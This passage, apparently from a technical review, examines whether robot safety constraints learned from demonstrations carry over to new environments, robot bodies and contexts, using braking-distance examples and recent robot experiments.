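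Jang and colleagues attribute this drop to traces of the old task in the learned constraints. To test this, they measured the correlation between each method's learned constraint and the true task reward in 100 simple reaching environments, and found it was close to zero for their own method and high for the others. This is good evidence that the split works when the list of task features is right. If the list left out something the demonstrators liked, such as walking past the flower beds, that preference would end up in the residual, and the robot would treat it as a rule.

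Jang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. After 16 demonstrations with a bar, the arm carried a T-shaped object on its tray without tilting it far. In a separate test, the arm moved a ball along a new curved wall. They give no success rates for the real robot, so these trials show only that the transfer can work.

### Rules about order and timing in new surroundings

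Cho and colleagues ran similar tests for ILCL, which learns temporal-logic formulas. They kept each learned formula and trained a new policy for each new environment. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. The five baselines, including transferable constraint learning, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of test episodes, with one exception. On the roller task, one imitation method had a lower rate, but it often got stuck at the start. Most of the baselines could not have succeeded, because they learn a cost on single states, which cannot express rules about order.

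ILCL still broke the true rule in 63.3% of test episodes on the peg task. To find out how much of this was due to the learned formula, Cho and colleagues took one formula per task and looked only at runs that fully obeyed it. The table shows how often those runs broke the true rule.

| Task | What changed in the test | True rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid coloured regions | Number, size and position of the regions, in a larger area | 1.3% |
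| Visit colours in order | Number, size and position of the regions, in a larger area | 18.5% |
| Press a roller on a surface | Shape of the surface | 0% |
| Insert a peg in a hole | Tilt of the hole: 45° or 90° either way, against at most 10° in the demonstrations | 11.2% |

The gap between 63.3% and 11.2% on the peg task suggests that most violations came from policies that did not satisfy the formula. Cho and colleagues point out that their training method softens the constraint to earn more reward, and that one bad time step makes the whole episode count as a violation. The evidence for the formulas is therefore better than the headline figure suggests, but it rests on one formula per task.

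The peg formula could still hold after such a large change in the hole's angle because Cho and colleagues measured the peg's position and tilt relative to the hole. "Tilt the peg by more than 35° from the hole" means the same thing whichever way the hole faces. If they had measured tilt relative to the floor, a formula learned from nearly level holes would have been wrong for a hole in a wall.

The formula also worked on a real arm with holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25°. However, for each hole the arm needed four hours of further training, within a limit of 10,000 steps on the real robot, to learn to insert the peg while obeying the formula.

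### New bodies

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues tested whether a constraint learned from one simulated robot would hold for two others. They learned it from a four-legged ant whose true rule was not to go more than 3 units behind the starting point. One of the new robots was the same ant with two legs disabled. The other was a point robot with a different goal, rewarded for moving anticlockwise round a circle with a radius of 10 units. A robot that stayed on that circle would spend about 40% of each lap in the forbidden area, so the new goal conflicted with the rule.

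With constraints learned by the method of Anwar and colleagues, both new robots earned about as much reward over five random seeds as an expert that knew the rule. The new robots never broke the constraints produced by the plain classifier and the adversarial method, but they earned even less than a robot that ignored the rule and whose episode ended at its first violation. These constraints apparently forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. The adversarial method had done as well as the method of Anwar and colleagues on the original ant, so the difference between them appeared only when the constraints were transferred.

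Transferring the constraint to the point robot required a person to choose its inputs. The ant's state consists of 113 numbers, most of which describe parts that a point robot does not have, so Anwar and colleagues learned the constraint again from the ant using only its two position coordinates. These were enough because the true rule depends on position alone. An engineer who did not already know the rule would have to guess which measurements to keep.

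### States from which failure is unavoidable

Qadri and colleagues gave a general reason to doubt that constraints carry over from one body to another. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) straight towards a tree and cannot steer. At speed v, a car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. A sluggish car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres, while an agile one that brakes at 8 needs 25. At 30 metres from the tree, a crash is therefore already unavoidable for the sluggish car but not for the agile one.

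The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit the tree, so it depends only on where the tree is. The backward reachable tube is larger because it also contains every state from which a collision is unavoidable, so it depends on the car as well. Weak brakes can make a collision unavoidable, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, notes that disturbances and changes in the surroundings can also carry a robot from a permitted state into certain failure.

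Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma about two instructions that an expert might follow: "never enter the failure set" and "never enter the tube". The instructions lead to the same best policies, whatever the reward:

- A policy that never hits the tree can never enter the tube, because a collision would then be certain.
- A policy that never enters the tube can never hit the tree, because the tube includes the failure set.

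The two instructions permit the same policies, so the best permitted policy is the same under both. A driver who thinks only about trees will therefore drive identically to one who thinks about braking distances, and we couldn't distinguish them from any number of recordings.

The theorem then identifies which of the two sets a learner recovers. It follows one round of an idealised version of the game that Kim and colleagues devised, in which a policy and a constraint compete:

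1. The learner trains a policy with no constraint. Because training rewards randomness, this policy has some chance of visiting every state.
2. The learner finds the cost function that best separates its own states from the expert's. The ideal one is c(s) = log( learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s ).
3. Inside the tube, the expert's visits are zero, so the cost is infinite.
4. Outside the tube, the expert also acts with some randomness and has some chance of visiting every state, so the cost is finite.

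The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube. The constraint includes the expert's braking distance as well as the tree.

The last step requires full coverage, meaning that the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. If the expert never drives across a harmless meadow, the learner will forbid it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of several tasks make it easier, because the proof still works if we add up the visits from all the tasks. An engineer could also ask for demonstrations where the learner is unsure, as in the active method Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, although that method concentrates on the boundary.

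The lemma applies more widely than the theorem because it concerns the experts' behaviour and therefore limits every method that learns hard constraints from their paths. The theorem assumes a classifier that can judge each state separately and has no preference for small constraints. A learner that looks for the fewest prohibitions might mark only the tree as forbidden. That answer fits the recordings equally well, so the choice would depend on the preference built into the method.

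### An agile car and a sluggish one

To see whether this happens with an imperfect learner, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Each car's state was its position and heading. Both cars moved forward at a speed of 0.6 by default. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the sluggish car, both limits were 0.7. A disturbance, such as wind, could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

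With these numbers, the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and the sluggish one at only 0.1. An agile car facing the obstacle can therefore back away faster than the wind pushes it forward, but a sluggish car has to turn away in time, so its tube is much larger.

Qadri and colleagues used policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle to collect about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied start and goal positions. They ran Kim and colleagues' method on each set and, for comparison, computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million states. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes for both cars. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, while the sluggish car's extended well beyond it.

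The match was not exact. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in coverage, since training a policy for each of about 200 tasks already took a lot of computation, which made it hard to add more. The test also had only one obstacle and relied partly on comparing pictures, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real vehicle.

It does help explain some earlier results. Qadri and colleagues observe that research in this field commonly uses agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost identical, so researchers could easily believe they had recovered the true constraint. The transfers by Anwar and colleagues also avoided the problem. The ant with two disabled legs was presumably less agile than the ant that supplied the demonstrations, and the constraint for the point robot used only position.

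### Moving a limit from one vehicle to another

A limit learned from the sluggish car forbids being within 50 metres of the tree at 20 metres per second. The agile car needs only 25 metres, so if it obeys this limit, it will start braking twice as far away as necessary. If the only route passes between two trees, the limits around them may overlap and leave no permitted way through, even though the agile car could drive through safely.

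The reverse transfer works better. For a car that can stop almost instantly, the tube is just the tree. If the sluggish car inherits that constraint and plans far enough ahead, its planner will find that it must start braking 50 metres from the tree. By the lemma, its best policy is then the same as if it had been given its own tube. A one-second planning horizon would be too short, because it covers only 20 metres of road and the car needs 50 metres to stop.

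Qadri and colleagues also consider a limit learned from a moderately agile car and applied to a sluggish one. They conclude that the sluggish car would again be too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumption that the moderate car's tube lies inside the sluggish car's. Under that assumption, a sluggish car that stays out of its own tube also stays out of the smaller one, so the inherited limit adds no restriction. For example, a limit learned from a car that needs 40 metres to stop makes no difference to a car that needs 50.

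Their concern is justified when neither tube contains the other. A lorry might brake poorly but hold a tight turn, while a sports car brakes well but slides on gravel. Under the other's constraint, each would face some restrictions it does not need. In all these cases, the conclusions come from reasoning about the sets. Qadri and colleagues do not report training one car under the other's limit, so the reward lost to excess caution is unknown.

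### Two proposed remedies

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several bodies, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. Each constraint's forbidden set contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and adding bodies can only shrink that intersection. With enough variety among the bodies, it should approach the failure set.

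Intersecting the tubes helps more when the bodies have different strengths, such as one car that brakes well and another that turns well. If one car is better than the others at everything, its tube lies inside all of theirs, so the intersection is that car's tube and recording only that car would have been enough. The intersection forbids only what every constraint forbids. If gaps in coverage lead one constraint to forbid a harmless meadow, another that permits the meadow can correct the mistake. But if even one constraint wrongly permits part of the tree, the intersection permits it too.

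Recording demonstrations on many bodies takes a lot of work. For rewards, earlier work, including a theorem by Cao and colleagues, had shown that a reward can carry over to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Their learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on how much data it needs, and its rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers. A version for constraints could help an engineer choose which vehicles to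 record, but the intersection method still needs to be tested.

The other remedy is to learn the constraint only from features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as the distance to the nearest tree, leaving out the car's speed and heading. A driver who approaches a tree at walking pace shows that being close to it is safe in itself. If the recordings include enough slow driving, the learned limit will move closer to the tree. Qadri and colleagues add the condition that the new vehicle must be able to match the expert's behaviour on those features.

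Anwar and colleagues reduced the ant's state to its position, which leaves out speed. This is a problem when the rule depends on speed. A limit based only on distance would treat a car parked one metre from a pedestrian the same as one passing at that distance at 70 km/h. But an inferred constraint may include speed either because the rule does or because of the expert's brakes. Someone has to decide which, and the lemma implies that the expert's behaviour is not always enough to tell.

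### Recent tests on robots

Two papers from 2026 use features of this kind on real robots. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, learn from video with depth measurements. Their method picks out a few points on each object and tracks them in three dimensions. It then uses the KKT conditions to infer two kinds of limit: a minimum distance between a point and the centre of an object, and a limit on how far the line between two points may turn from a fixed direction. In one example, a person turns a hammer and inserts it, and the method divides the task into three stages, each with its own limits.

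A limit on the distance between two objects still makes sense when the objects move. The robot can therefore plan from a new start to a new goal, and it adds a safety margin to account for the growing error in its predictions. Qiu and colleagues report that their method was safer and succeeded more often than the baselines, both in simulation and on hardware, in tasks from navigation to handling rigid and flexible objects. However, the method measures angles against fixed axes in the room, so an angle limit learned at a level table would not turn with the table if someone tilted it, unlike the formula that Cho and colleagues learned relative to the hole.

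*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports the most successful transfer on real hardware. The robot breaks one demonstration into a sequence of physical contacts, stores only the type and order of the contacts, and finds the exact positions and shapes again by touch. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven real multi-stage tasks, and the method generalised to new object positions, new local shapes and unmodelled contact dynamics.

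The robot received more help than the title suggests, because it also explored on its own and people corrected it when a variation was too unfamiliar. More importantly, a constraint in this paper is a physical contact that helps the robot, such as an edge that guides its movement. A robot that loses the contact usually fails at the task and can detect the failure. A robot that breaks a social or safety rule may finish its task sooner, so a high success rate with contacts is little evidence that inferred rules would hold in new situations.

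### Changes of context

Researchers have rarely tested whether inferred constraints hold when the circumstances behind a rule change. Suppose the owner of the garden keeps people off the lawn because she has just sown it. A robot that has learned "keep off the grass" will still go around the lawn next year, when crossing it would do no harm. If she then sows a bare flower bed, the robot will drive over the seed, because the rule it learned covers only grass. The learned rule is too strict in the first case and too lax in the second, and the original recordings include neither situation.

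A more accurate constraint would not fix this. The robot would need recordings from before and after the grass grew, and a measurement that distinguishes them, such as the height of the grass. Even then, it would have learned about only two contexts and might not recognise a third. People can often handle an unfamiliar case because they know what the rule is for, as in the study of queue-jumping, but a record of states and actions doesn't include the rule's purpose.

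A learner that inferred the Highway Code's two-second gap between cars from recordings made in dry weather would leave at most half the recommended gap in the rain. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed distance inferred from old recordings could be too cautious or dangerously lax. They suggest using neural networks to track how a constraint changes over time, and having learners keep updating their constraints from new observations.

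The same survey notes that weather, temperature and local driving styles can differ between the place where a system learns and the place where it works. Xu and Liu's robust method allows for disturbed dynamics but not a change in the reward. Liu and colleagues also wrote that researchers had not extensively studied whether learned constraints carry over to real-world control. Since then, tests on real robots have changed the objects, the layout and the contact dynamics, but not the purpose of the rule.

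The closest work on changes of context uses written rules. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a robot a library of safety rules for working at a table and train a model to choose which ones apply. For example, a rule about liquids applies if electronic devices are nearby, and a rule about sharp objects applies if a person is within reach. One model describes a photograph of the scene in words, and another scores each rule using the description and the task. The robot applies every rule with a positive score. A separate model inspects the resulting plan, and the robot asks a person for help if the plan fails three inspections.

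Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the selection model may choose irrelevant rules or leave out critical ones, and that a fixed library cannot cover every hazard. They therefore use the inspecting model's corrections, once a further check has approved them, to retrain the selection model and add rules to the library. The selection model starts with written rules, and people labelled which ones applied to each training example. Learning constraints from demonstrations would be harder, because the learner would have to infer both the rules and which ones apply.

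Driving would be a good way to test whether inferred constraints hold in a new context, because following distances are easy to measure. Researchers could infer a following distance from recordings of dry roads and compare it with the distances drivers keep in the rain, or infer it in one country and check it in another. There seems to be no published test of this kind, even though merging in bad weather is one of the field's standard examples. The highway benchmark could not provide one in its present form because its limits are fixed.
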